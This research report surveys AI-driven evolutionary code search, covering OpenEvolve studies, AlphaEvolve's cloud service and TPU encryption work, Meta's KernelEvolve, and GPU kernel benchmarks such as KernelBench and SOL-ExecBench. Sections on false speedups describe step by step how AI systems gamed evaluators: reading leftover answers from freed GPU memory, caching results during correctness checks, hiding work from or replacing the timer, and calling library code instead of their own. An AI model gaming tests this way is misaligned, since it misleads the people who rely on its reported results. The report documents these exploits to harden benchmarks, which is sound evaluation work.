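Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, applied OpenEvolve to 11 problems in computer systems, where researchers often already have a simulator and recorded workloads. Each search cost at most $20 and took at most 12 hours, not counting the hours or days people spent setting it up. Most of the searches matched or beat the best human design. A search for a way to compress a model's parameters did not, and the method it found made the model's predictions worse.

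One problem was how to finish a job cheaply by a deadline. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, at 60 to 90% off, but can take them back at any moment. The best published policy keeps the job on a steady schedule. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable the spare machines have been recently and skips those likely to be taken back soon. On average it saved 7% more than the published policy. The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, but the reported results cover the full set, which presumably includes that 30%. Google's test of its Borg rule was stricter because it used fresh snapshots.

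The result also depended on the search budget. In a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the team gave three open systems 100 rounds each, compared with 400 in the original search. OpenEvolve's policies now cost more on average than the published one (107 to 113 on the team's scale, against 102), as did ShinkaEvolve's. Policies from GEPA, a system in which the model writes down lessons from its failures, cost less, at 96 to 99. OpenEvolve did best in 9 of 20 cases, more than any other system.

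The Berkeley team also had a rare chance to compare public tools with a company's private code. Some AI models are divided into parts called experts, which are spread across many GPUs. Some experts are busier than others, so a program has to keep redistributing them to balance the load. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had published a slow program for this, and the team had access to a much faster one from an unnamed leading AI company. Starting from DeepSeek's version, ShinkaEvolve found a program that balanced the load about as well as the private one and took 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

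This is good evidence that outsiders can sometimes beat private code for a few dollars, but the practical value of the speedup is less clear. If a system redistributed its experts once a minute and stopped work each time, saving 18 milliseconds would recover 0.03% of its time. The team measured the speedup in a 168-line simulator, with workloads made from public datasets.

#### A rule for each workload

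Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, evolved rules for deciding what to remove from a full cache. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a public simulator and public recordings of storage traffic. They ran eight searches, each testing 500 rules on a single recording. Every winning rule matched or beat all 14 existing rules on the recording it had evolved on.

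The rules varied in how well they worked on other recordings. Of four rules evolved on recordings from one collection, the best beat all 14 existing rules on 48% of the recordings in that collection, and the worst did so on 14%. An older, hand-written rule called GDSF did better on average than any of the four. The researchers intend to generate a new rule for every workload rather than find a general one, but their results add some evidence that the Borg rule may not work as well on other clusters.

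CodeEvolve's results on a textbook packing problem support the same conclusion. Its rule wasted less space than an earlier AI-written rule when the bins had a capacity of 500, but wasted more when they had a capacity of 100.

#### How close this comes to Borg

In all these studies, as at Google, a model rewrites a fairly short program and a simulator scores it on recorded workloads. But choosing a machine for one job with a deadline is a much smaller problem than packing all the jobs in a worldwide fleet. Placing virtual machines in a data centre is closer to what Borg does. In *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement*, Lee and Tang (2026) tested packing algorithms on real datasets from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They did not use evolutionary search, but an outsider could build an evaluator for such a search from the same kind of data or from the public Borg records.

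The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve's scheduling work with several similar projects, including the Berkeley team's. Some tested their results on real clusters, but AlphaEvolve is the only one reported to be in production use. Outsiders have therefore repeated the kind of search Google ran on Borg, but they have not repeated the production rollout that made Google's 0.7% figure convincing.

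### What the search itself contributes

A high final score does not show whether the search produced something new or just adjusted numbers. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They kept every program so they could test what each change had done.

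Much of the work was wasted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. After 100 rounds, the final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program. The model most often adjusted numbers, but the edits most likely to help were those that added an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure.

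The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs and tuned the numbers in them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that needs no language model once somebody has identified the numbers to tune. With 24 tests per program, this matched or beat the full run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. So for mathematical problems, at least, stopping a search early and tuning the best program with ordinary software may be cheaper. Google did something similar when it retuned three numbers in its code-layout rule for Search.

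The loop is still useful. When Assumpção and colleagues had the model start from the same program every time, it did worse than the full system, as in Google's ablations. Gains can also come from changes in design rather than tuning. In *HELIOS* (2026), a language model evolved a policy for placing work across several clouds. Two design changes produced the gains, while all seven attempts to fine-tune the best policy made it worse. That search tested only 19 candidates, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the Borg formula contains no adjustable constants, so its advantage over Google's old rule probably comes from its structure too.

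Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored the competitive programming solutions on private tests not used in the search. For two of the four systems, the solutions had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. An outsider with enough recorded data can guard against this by holding some back for a final test, as Google did.

### Google's cloud service

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that customers must supply a starting program and an evaluator, as Google's own engineers do.

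Google's service generates candidate programs and sends them to the customer, whose own machines test them and return the scores. A company can therefore keep its evaluator, test data and hardware private, but it must share the code it wants improved. Google Cloud's documentation, *Use AlphaEvolve*, includes add-ons that let a coding assistant set up and run an experiment. The add-ons work only with Python and, for now, on one part of the code at a time.

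The announcement quotes many customers. These are some of the gains that they report:

| Company | What it improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | A pipeline for training machine learning models | Twice the throughput |
| JetBrains (programming tools) | Speed of its code editor | 15–20% |
| FM Logistic (warehousing) | Routes for warehouse staff | 10.4% |
| Kinaxis (supply-chain software) | Forecasting | Over 22% better accuracy and over 90% less running time |
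| Coolblue (online shop) | Demand forecasts | Over 5% less error |

All of these are company statements in Google's marketing. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) points out that no independent benchmarks support them and that the announcement gives no price. As with the Borg rule, the gains also depend on how good the original programs were, though FM Logistic says it had already optimised its routes heavily.

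Klarna's case is the most relevant to AI development. Its search tested nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks, on a pipeline whose results had to be reproducible to satisfy financial rules. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory also used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer, but the announcement gives no speedup figure.

The service replaces only the search system. Klarna and JetBrains already had their own workloads and live systems, so their gains suggest that a company doesn't need Google's infrastructure if it has its own.

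### Encryption on Google's chips

The best-documented recent case involves fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but needs between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much computing and memory as working on unencrypted data. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up three operations from two existing code libraries, jaxite and CROSS.

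The largest gain was on bootstrapping, an operation that one form of this encryption relies on. AlphaEvolve cut its time from 10 milliseconds to 4 in three steps:

1. It grouped the repetitions of a loop into eights so that they could share data instead of loading it again each time, which brought the time down to 7.8 milliseconds.
2. It split a large array in two, so that the chip could load data while it was calculating. This brought the time down to 6.3 milliseconds.
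3. It removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which saved most of the rest.

The other two operations, from CROSS, became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

The evaluator ran each candidate on a real TPU and checked its answers. An early version of the evaluator did not try every value in a small lookup table, so the researchers extended it to close the loophole. Speeding up polynomial multiplication alone did not reduce the total time, so they let AlphaEvolve change a larger part of the code and scored candidates on the whole operation. A programmer reviews the best program before it goes into the library.

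All but one of the authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and the AlphaEvolve team helped them set up the experiment. Several had helped write jaxite, and the one from Georgia Tech was CROSS's lead author. They used 100 TPUs and found the improvements within 24 hours. Running that many chips for a full day takes 2,400 chip-hours, which would cost $4,800 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding the cost of the language models.

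But an outsider could now repeat most of this work. Both starting libraries are public, the paper includes much of its prompts, and Google rents out the same type of TPU and sells access to AlphaEvolve. The evaluator and the expertise would be the hard parts to replace. Checking the bootstrapping result is much easier because the three changes are also public, so anyone can rent a single TPU and time the code with and without them.

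### What outsiders have reproduced

Outsiders have built open systems that use the same basic loop as AlphaEvolve. Some get similar scores on the same mathematical problems, but nobody outside Google can confirm that they work the same way in detail. Customers of Google's paid service can use AlphaEvolve without reproducing its method.

Reusing a result and reproducing a gain depend on what Google published in each case:

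| AlphaEvolve result | What outsiders can reuse or test on | Gain reproduced outside Google? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | Definitions, evaluators and some solutions | Yes, on some problems |
| Borg scheduling rule | The formula and old workload records | No |
| Tile sizes for Gemini's kernel | Nothing specific to the result | No |
| Attention kernel | Nothing specific to the result | No |
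| TPU circuits | Nothing specific to the result | No |
| Spanner's merging rules | Nothing specific to the result | No |
| Compiler rule for smaller programs | The full code of the rule | No |
| Cache policies | The simulator and workload recordings | No |
| Code-layout rule | The public programs used as tests | No |
| Encryption on TPUs | Both starting libraries and the changes to jaxite | No |

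A "no" means that no outside group appears to have published a reproduction. A group with enough time and money could try to reproduce the encryption, compiler and cache results, but outsiders can't attempt this for Gemini's kernel or the TPU circuits.

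## Meta's KernelEvolve and code for Meta's own chips

Meta often needs a kernel where none exists, for a chip that it designed itself and that public language models have little information about. It built KernelEvolve to write such kernels, whereas AlphaEvolve needs a working program to start from. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by Meta's KernelEvolve Team, explains how the system works, and Meta's announcement of the same name, *KernelEvolve* (2026), adds results for whole models.

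### Too many kernels to write by hand

Meta uses more than 1,500 models to choose adverts. Fast models narrow millions of candidate adverts to hundreds, and slower models rank those. The models run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Meta mixes suppliers to cut costs and avoid depending on any one of them, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

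Each operation in a model needs a separate kernel for each type of chip, and the KernelEvolve team estimates that an expert takes two to eight weeks to write and tune one. Meta's models use more than 200 operations just to prepare their input data. Covering 200 operations on three types of chip would require 600 kernels, which would take one expert 23 to 92 years.

A kernel tuned for one generation of a chip also tends to run poorly on the next, and Meta plans four generations of MTIA in two years. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes the first one designed for training recommenders. Another, the MTIA 450, is due in 2027 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027*).

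A missing kernel can do more harm than a slow one. Preparing the data takes little arithmetic, but if Meta's MTIA chips have no kernel for one of the steps, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers. Sending the data between servers adds 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the whole system has less than 100 milliseconds to choose an advert.

### From request to finished kernel

An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. KernelEvolve then repeats six steps:

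1. It fetches relevant documents from a store and adds them to the prompt.
2. A language model writes a candidate kernel, usually in Triton, a programming language that works on all three makers' chips.
3. The system compiles the candidate and runs it on the target chip.
4. It compares the output with that of the same operation in PyTorch, the software in which Meta writes its models.
5. Profiling tools record where the kernel spends its time, and a language model turns the measurements into a report on what to improve.
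6. A search algorithm chooses which candidate to develop next.

The loop ends when the kernel is fast enough, the budget runs out or progress stalls. A candidate's score is

(running time of compiled PyTorch) / (running time of the kernel),

or zero if the kernel crashes or gives wrong answers. For example, a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 3 scores 1.5. Engineers can choose a greedy search, which always builds on the best candidate, an evolutionary search, or Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends some attempts on candidates it has rarely tried. One search ran for 300 steps.

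The language model can be a commercial one (the paper names Claude 4.5 and GPT-5) or one of Meta's own. The team does not break its results down by model, so it is hard to tell how much a better model would help.

Meta's announcement describes the correctness check as "bitwise", which would mean the outputs match exactly. According to the paper, the outputs only have to agree within a tolerance, which is normal because different kernels round differently. In the one test that Meta published in full, the tolerance is about 0.0001, and the published statistics suggest that typical outputs are around 0.05. A kernel that returned only zeros would therefore fail this test, although it would pass on some KernelBench problems.

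A model may also be able to make its own test easier if it can change the whole candidate file, which contains the PyTorch version and the code that creates the test inputs as well as the kernel. The document store includes rules against cheating, for example by calling a ready-made library instead of writing a kernel. The team does not report how often models broke these rules.

Much of the system's speed comes from Meta's infrastructure. Setting up the software for a test can take more than ten minutes, but Meta cuts the wait to seconds by preparing the software in advance and rebuilding it regularly. The tests run on a shared pool of hundreds of GPUs and MTIA chips. KernelEvolve can also search Meta's internal codebase of billions of lines for examples to put in the prompt.

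### Private documents for a private chip

MTIA works differently from a GPU. The version the paper describes has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two small processor cores and several units that each do only one kind of task, such as matrix multiplication. An element can pass data directly to its neighbour, so the neighbour doesn't have to load it from memory. Meta has added commands to its own version of Triton to control these features.

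Public training data contains very little about programming Meta's MTIA chips. Without further information, a language model writes ordinary GPU code, which either fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong answers. For instance, MTIA can only read memory in blocks aligned to 32 bytes, and ordinary Triton code may ignore this restriction.

KernelEvolve's store holds at least 100 documents, with 15 to 40 for each type of chip. They include architecture descriptions, lists of commands, debugging advice and sample code. The system chooses documents based on what went wrong in the last test. If the compiler rejects an MTIA command, it retrieves the pages on Meta's additions to Triton. If the profiler shows that the unit for functions such as exponentials is mostly idle, it retrieves the list of commands that use that unit. The model's parameters stay the same, and all the new information about the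 chip comes from the prompt. For a new chip, Meta's engineers would write a new set of documents instead of thousands of kernels.

The KernelEvolve team calls the documents critical but did not publish an ablation without them. But in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, another group at Meta (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) found that simple prompts without MTIA documents worked best for TritorX, its own system for writing MTIA kernels. The group explains that comprehensive documentation for a new chip tends to arrive late, and that its early attempts to put the hardware rules in the prompt took a lot of manual work.

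TritorX gets its information about the chip from three handwritten examples and from error messages. Meta's MTIA compiler reports kernel errors in detail, and a separate program catches unsupported commands and attempts to cheat. Removing that program lowered the share of operations with a correct kernel from 55.3% to 48.9% with one open model and from 72.0% to 68.7% with another.

The two findings may be compatible, because TritorX is designed only to produce correct kernels, while KernelEvolve is designed to make them fast as well. An error message can show that code is wrong, but not that the chip has a faster way to do the same thing, so documents may matter more for speed. Either way, the information about MTIA has to come from Meta, through its documents or its compiler.

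### How many kernels were correct

KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 problems in KernelBench. Meta also said in its announcement that every kernel was faster than the PyTorch version, but the paper reports only that they were correct.

The team also chose 160 standard PyTorch operations, such as addition and cosine, and had KernelEvolve write each one for NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and the third version of MTIA. All 480 kernels were correct. Many were probably no faster than the existing code, because simple operations leave little to improve. The paper shows the searches for six of them. The cosine kernel ended up about three times as fast as PyTorch, two others were about as fast as PyTorch, and the addition kernel reached only 70% of PyTorch's speed.

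Hammond and colleagues tested TritorX more broadly, on 568 operations with more than 20,000 checks from PyTorch's own test suite. An operation counted only if its kernel passed every check. They covered 481 operations, or 84.7%, by combining many runs on 200 MTIA chips. This figure is not comparable to KernelEvolve's 100%, because the KernelEvolve team describes its 160 operations as relatively simple.

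Hammond and colleagues then recorded the inputs to operations in four models during training, two of them public designs and two internal to Meta. Only 80 to 84% of the kernels that had passed the whole public test suite worked on these inputs. After TritorX revised the kernels using the recorded inputs, 87 to 100% worked. Meta's workload records thus exposed errors that even a large public test suite had missed.

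### Speedups and what they were measured against

The most detailed results are for a convolution, which slides a small window along a sequence, in this case a user's recent actions. The team compared its kernels with PyTorch's ordinary version and with a common workaround that treats the sequence as an image so PyTorch can use a more heavily tuned library. All the tests used the data shapes of a production model.

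| Chip | Speed relative to ordinary PyTorch | Speed relative to the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

The gain on MTIA is by far the largest, probably because the existing code there was the weakest.

A data-preparation kernel shows the same effect between two versions of MTIA. On the older version, PyTorch had to send some of the work back to the server's main processor, and the kernel was up to 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch. The newer version supports more of the standard operations, and there the kernel was at most 1.36 times as fast, and slower than PyTorch on the largest batch.

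KernelEvolve's kernels are also specialised. On a much larger shape that the team picked at random, the H100 convolution kernel took about twice as long as the workaround. In production, Meta's software switches back to the standard code wherever the new kernel would be slower.

Some of the paper's headline speedups are higher than Meta would see in normal use:

- The largest, 17 times, is for an MTIA kernel whose test the team does not describe.
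- A kernel for InterFormer, one of Meta's recommender designs, appears in the summary as 2.5 times as fast. It comes close to that only on small batches. At the batch size Meta uses in production, it is 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.
- A kernel that shortens users' histories appears as 9.8 times as fast, but the gain in end-to-end production tests was about 2 times. PyTorch's version also handled the features one after another, which made it easy to beat.

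The results for WuKong, another recommender design, are more convincing. KernelEvolve merged two matrix multiplications into one kernel, so the intermediate result stayed in the chip's fast memory. For most WuKong models in use at Meta, the merged kernel ran 2 to 4 times as fast as compiled PyTorch.

#### Whole models

Meta reports that with KernelEvolve, the advertising model Andromeda can handle over 60% more requests on NVIDIA GPUs than a version that already used compiled PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries. It also reports that KernelEvolve made training another advertising model on MTIA more than 25% faster.

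Handling 60% more requests means each one takes 37.5% less time on the chip. By Amdahl's law, the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have accounted for at least that share of the running time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that new kernels could plausibly improve 58.2% of a recommender's running time. If the same is true of Andromeda, the new kernels would have to be about 2.8 times as fast as the old ones on average. A speedup that large seems possible given the WuKong kernel, but it is well above the 1.62 times for convolution on the H100. Meta has not listed the kernels it replaced or described how it measured the gain, so outsiders can't rule out that other changes contributed.

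#### Engineering time

Both the paper and the announcement claim KernelEvolve reduces weeks of expert work to hours. Neither gives a record of hours for any kernel or says how long engineers spent reviewing the results. The cost of the language models is also unknown, since the team leaves measuring it to future work. Building the system also took a lot of expert time. The paper names 24 core contributors, seven of them from the group that writes MTIA's software.

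### A private record of past searches

KernelEvolve keeps every candidate it has tried, with its score and an analysis, and can use these records in later searches. Liao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Graphs*, tested how much this helps. They ran 100-step searches with no, occasional or frequent access to past results, three times each.

The share of broken candidate kernels fell from 55% without access to past results to 21% with frequent access. Searches with access found a kernel 1.2 times as fast as the baseline within about five steps, compared with 51 steps for searches without it, and used 52% fewer tokens for each working kernel.

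However, the best kernel came from a search without past results and ran at 1.49 times the baseline's speed, compared with 1.36 times for the best kernel from a search that used them. Frequent reuse made the model try fewer combinations of strategies, 8 compared with 20 when it started from nothing. An outsider with no records would therefore probably spend more on each search, but might not end up with worse kernels. Three runs per setting are too few to be sure.

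Meta also uses the records to train smaller models that write kernels with less compute. Outsiders can't use those records, though they could collect their own by running many searches.

### What outsiders could rebuild

Outsiders could rebuild most of the method for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, because the paper describes the loop in detail and Triton, PyTorch and several of the profiling tools are public. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* describes an open alternative, an agent that wrote correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems and whose code anyone can download.

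Outsiders can easily check the result for a GPU convolution kernel, because the paper's appendix contains the kernel's code, both PyTorch versions and the test script. Meta could not release its production data, so the script generates random numbers with similar statistics, which the team says give equivalent speedups. Outsiders' timings may still differ a little, because Meta uses a slightly different version of Triton internally. The team picked this kernel at random from several good ones, so it may not be the fastest. The paper also gives production data shapes for WuKong and InterFormer, which outsiders could use to search for their own kernels.

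Much less is available for MTIA:

| What the work needed | For NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | For MTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | On sale or for rent | Only at Meta |
| Compiler | Public | Not released |
| Hardware documents | Public manuals, but not Meta's own notes | Not released, apart from descriptions in papers |
| Profiling tools | Mostly public | Not released |
| Finished kernels | One, with its test script | None in full |
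| Workload records | Some data shapes and summary statistics | Some data shapes |

Meta has not released KernelEvolve, its search records, or the models and traffic behind the 60% and 25% gains, so nobody outside the company can reproduce those gains, even on NVIDIA GPUs.

Outsiders could test the document-store idea on a different chip that has a manual and a compiler but is so little known that public models write poor code for it. They would run the same model on the same operations, with and without the manual, and compare how many kernels are correct and how fast they run. Neither group at Meta has published such a comparison.

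## Kernel-writing agents on public benchmarks

Public benchmarks remove most of the obstacles that outsiders face with Meta's MTIA chips. Anyone can download the tasks and the evaluator and rent the chips, so benchmark results give an idea of how far a team can get without a company's private code or workload records. Some of the teams that entered in 2026 work for Amazon and Google and had ample funding, but the tasks they worked on are open to anyone.

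### What the benchmarks measure

KernelBench, from 2025, tests whether a language model can replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel that does the same thing. Its 250 main problems are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. The evaluator compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's and then times both. The usual metric is the share of problems on which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch, where *p* is often 1.

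Beating PyTorch's ordinary mode is a fairly low bar, because that mode runs operations one by one without combining them. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) add in *SOL-ExecBench* that the complete models are old and that a kernel can beat PyTorch without using any features of recent chips.

Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA built SOL-ExecBench as a harder benchmark. They used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models and kept 235 as problems. Each problem comes with a specification, a PyTorch version that defines the correct output, and usually 16 sets of input sizes. The target chip is NVIDIA's B200.

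A kernel has to be correct on every set of sizes, over several trials with random inputs. The evaluator sets the tolerance separately for each case. It also rejects all-zero outputs when the correct answer isn't all zeros, which closes one of the loopholes in KernelBench. To time a kernel, it fixes the chip's clock speed, empties the cache before each run and averages over three rounds of 50 runs.

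The score depends on two reference times. One is the "speed of light", the shortest time the chip could possibly need given its peak arithmetic rate and memory speed. The other is a baseline that NVIDIA's own agents produced by speeding up the PyTorch version. NVIDIA has published the baseline's times but not its code. If the kernel takes time *T*, the baseline takes *B* and the speed of light is *L*, the score is

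(*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*)).

If *B* is 100 microseconds and *L* is 20, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 40 scores 0.8, and one that takes 20 scores 1. The baseline is stronger than KernelBench's, but NVIDIA's agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages to write it, so a kernel that beats it may still be slower than the best that human experts can write.

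Google's TPUs have had a comparable benchmark, *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), since July 2026. Of its 50 tasks, 33 are translated from KernelBench and 17 are taken from MaxText, Google's public library of language models. The baseline is the code that Google's XLA compiler produces, which already combines many operations. Experts also wrote kernels by hand for eight of the tasks.

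### False speedups

The best-known false speedups came from Sakana AI, the company that later built ShinkaEvolve. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that wrote kernels for KernelBench problems, some of them supposedly 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Within a day, a user on X had found that the system was exploiting the evaluation script. The claims, since withdrawn, depended on how the evaluator used memory:

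1. The evaluator ran the trusted PyTorch version, which left the right answer in a block of the GPU's memory.
2. PyTorch marked that block as free but did not erase it.
3. The candidate kernel asked for a block to put its own answer in, and got the same one.
4. The kernel did little or none of the calculation.
5. The evaluator looked in the block, found the right answer and passed the kernel.

A kernel that skips the required computation runs extremely fast, so an evolutionary search will keep it and build on it even if nobody intended this. Sakana AI responded with a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, and now also uses language models to check the kernels.

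Lin and colleagues found many more tricks when they ran their agents on SOL-ExecBench, and rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating. Some kernels saved the answer during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during timing. Others moved the work to a part of the GPU's queue that the timer did not cover, or replaced the timing function itself. One made an empty recording of GPU work for later replay. It wrote the right answer while making the recording, so it passed the check, and the timer then measured a replay that did nothing.

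SOL-ExecBench has a defence against each of these. It computes the right answers in a separate process, gives every run fresh inputs at new memory addresses, checks the timer for tampering and bans extra queues. A language model also reads each submission's code, and any kernel that runs faster than the hardware's theoretical limit, or "speed of light", is inspected. This last check would have caught the most extreme false speedup that Agarwal and colleagues found, but a wrong kernel with a believable speedup could still get through.

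*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when another group re-evaluated KernelBench results with a hardened version of the benchmark, the best model's speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch. Older KernelBench results are therefore weak evidence of speed unless somebody has rechecked them.

### CompoundingKernel

Qu and colleagues work at Amazon, and their system had the highest scores on three of SOL-ExecBench's four leaderboards on 11 November 2026. Every agent in it runs Claude Opus 5.5, a public model from Anthropic. The search for each problem starts from the PyTorch definition alone and repeats four steps:

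1. A controller agent reads the archive of correct kernels for that problem. It picks one to improve, or decides to start a new design, and writes a single instruction.
2. A second agent makes the change, then compiles and fixes the code until it works on one set of input sizes.
3. A B200 checks the kernel on all the sizes and times it.
4. If the kernel is correct, the system adds it to the archive with its timings and a note of which kernel it came from.

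Many agents work on a problem in parallel. They can search the web and read NVIDIA's public code, but they never see official scores or other people's kernels for the benchmark. The archive keeps slow kernels too, for the same reason that AlphaEvolve's database preserves variety. On one problem, an agent redesigned a kernel that was 9.7 times as fast as the baseline, and the new design was at first only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. Two steps later it was 14 times as fast, and eventually 27 times. On about a third of the problems, the best kernel was developed from one that was at least 10% slower than the best at the time.

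NVIDIA's site accepted a correct kernel for all 235 problems. Amazon published results for 209 of them, on which the kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few extreme values). The average speedup was about 4 times on single operations, 3.6 on combined ones and 9.2 on problems with low-precision numbers. Two kernels were slower than the baseline, one partly because a code review had rejected a version that fell back on a ready-made library.

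This is much better evidence than most companies offer for their kernels. The final check and timing ran on NVIDIA's machines, so a flaw in Amazon's evaluator could not have inflated the 4.40. Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed and gave inflated figures. The average speedup across all 235 kernels was 5.30 on those GPUs, compared with 4.47 when the team used NVIDIA's timings wherever it had them.

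As with any kernel speedup, the gain for a whole model will be smaller, and Qu and colleagues have not yet measured it.

#### Catching bad kernels in a large search

The final kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, far too long for people to check at the rate the agents produced them. Qu and colleagues therefore ran automatic tests on input sizes and extreme values that the benchmark leaves out. They tested about 95% of the kernels that set a new record for their problem, but only 2.6% of all candidates, because each test used GPU time.

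These tests sometimes made the search start again from a slower kernel. One kernel passed the official check at 5.73 times the baseline's speed but gave wrong answers on larger inputs, because its rounding errors grew with the size of the problem. The corrected version ran at 4.17 times the baseline's speed. The search continued from there and reached 15.2 times, so requiring correct answers did little to limit the final speed.

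The agents also wrote some kernels that timed several versions of themselves when they first ran and then used the fastest, a trick the team had not foreseen. On one problem, this continued for about a third of the run before the team banned it, and removing it made the kernel 6% slower. For a while, a bug in the team's scorer also caused it to count kernels as correct after testing them on too few input sizes.

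### Test machines as the bottleneck

At its peak, CompoundingKernel ran over a thousand agents at once. Early in the run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, but the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each test needs a GPU to itself for reliable timings, but the system reserved the GPU for the whole request, including 12 to 15 seconds of startup and the time spent compiling the kernel on a CPU.

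Qu and colleagues moved compiling out of the reserved time, made start-up almost instant, and made a few other changes. The number of kernels tested per hour rose by a factor of 3.6 on the same GPUs. They conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits the search. They have not tested this directly by varying the number of agents, and the 3.6-fold increase combines the effects of all the changes.

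In a separate experiment that supports the conclusion, the team compared its controller agent with a simple fixed formula for choosing which kernel to improve, giving each 24 hours per problem. The controller found the better kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it had also produced 2.4 times as many correct kernels, because the formula often left agents idle. When the team compared the two after equal numbers of kernels, the controller was ahead on only 15 of the 38 problems. Choosing well which kernel to improve seems to have mattered less than trying more kernels.

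Suppose a thousand agents each finish a kernel every ten minutes, for a total of 144,000 kernels a day. If each test reserves a GPU for a minute, the team needs 100 GPUs to keep up. If 50 seconds of that minute are spent compiling, and the team moves that step to cheap processors, it needs only 17 GPUs. At an assumed price of $5 an hour for each GPU, the GPU cost falls from $12,000 a day to about $2,000. A team with eight GPUs could not keep up with a thousand agents in either case, and would do better to run fewer agents and fix its test system first.

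Amazon has not published how many GPUs it used or what the search cost. Qu and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, worked with NVIDIA on all 235 problems using 27 B200s for about three weeks. If the GPUs ran continuously, that is roughly 13,600 GPU-hours, or $68,000 at the same assumed price, excluding the cost of the language model. A company or a well-funded laboratory could afford this, but most academic groups could not. *KernelArc* (2026), which describes another multi-agent system, covers only one problem from each of the benchmark's four categories, mainly because of limits on access and cost.

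A smaller budget may achieve most of the improvement. In Amazon's run, the first 2% of the tested kernels produced 81% of the total gain in score. But the score flattens out as a kernel approaches the hardware's theoretical speed limit, so the share would probably have been lower if the team had measured speedups instead. Much of the later effort went into small improvements that determined leaderboard rankings.

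#### Searching for a cheaper evaluator

DuoDiscover, which Shubham Agarwal, Akshat Gupta and others described in October 2026, addresses the bottleneck differently. Qu and colleagues summarise it as a group of agents that improve their programs against proxy evaluators, which take fewer resources to run than the real test. Separate tests then check whether a proxy still agrees with the true objective.

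For a kernel, a proxy might time 2 of the 16 sets of input sizes, so each test would take about an eighth of the time. The search could then find kernels that are fast on those two sets and slow on the rest. This is the same problem as false speedups, except that the evaluator is weak by design. The system therefore has to go back to the full test regularly and replace any proxy that ranks the candidates wrongly.

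The approach could matter most where the real test is slow, as with a new training method, which may take days to test. Testing a kernel on all its sizes takes only seconds or minutes. DuoDiscover has run on all 235 problems of SOL-ExecBench and on other GPU and TPU benchmarks, so other teams can at least compare its kernels with their own on the same tasks.

### Kernel-Smith and other systems

CompoundingKernel uses a public model as it is, while Du, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Smith*, trained their own model. The team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the chip company MetaX and Fudan University, collected 59,000 pieces of PyTorch code from public repositories and used an open DeepSeek model to improve them in a loop built on OpenEvolve. They then trained their model on the individual steps that had produced large speedups. Outsiders could run this search themselves to produce training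 data, whereas Meta trains its kernel-writing models on private records.

The resulting 235-billion-parameter model achieved a higher average speedup on KernelBench than Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, both now old, when all three were run in the same evolutionary loop. The researchers reduced the variation in their timings to within 1%, because noisy timings can cause the search to discard good kernels and keep ones that were fast only by chance. They also checked that each candidate's own kernel was running, because some models called PyTorch instead and got a speedup of about 1.

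Kernel-Smith has an online demo, and Du and colleagues share data on request by email. Outsiders can most easily inspect the code accepted by the maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for serving language models. Its acceptance is also some evidence that the kernels are useful outside a benchmark.

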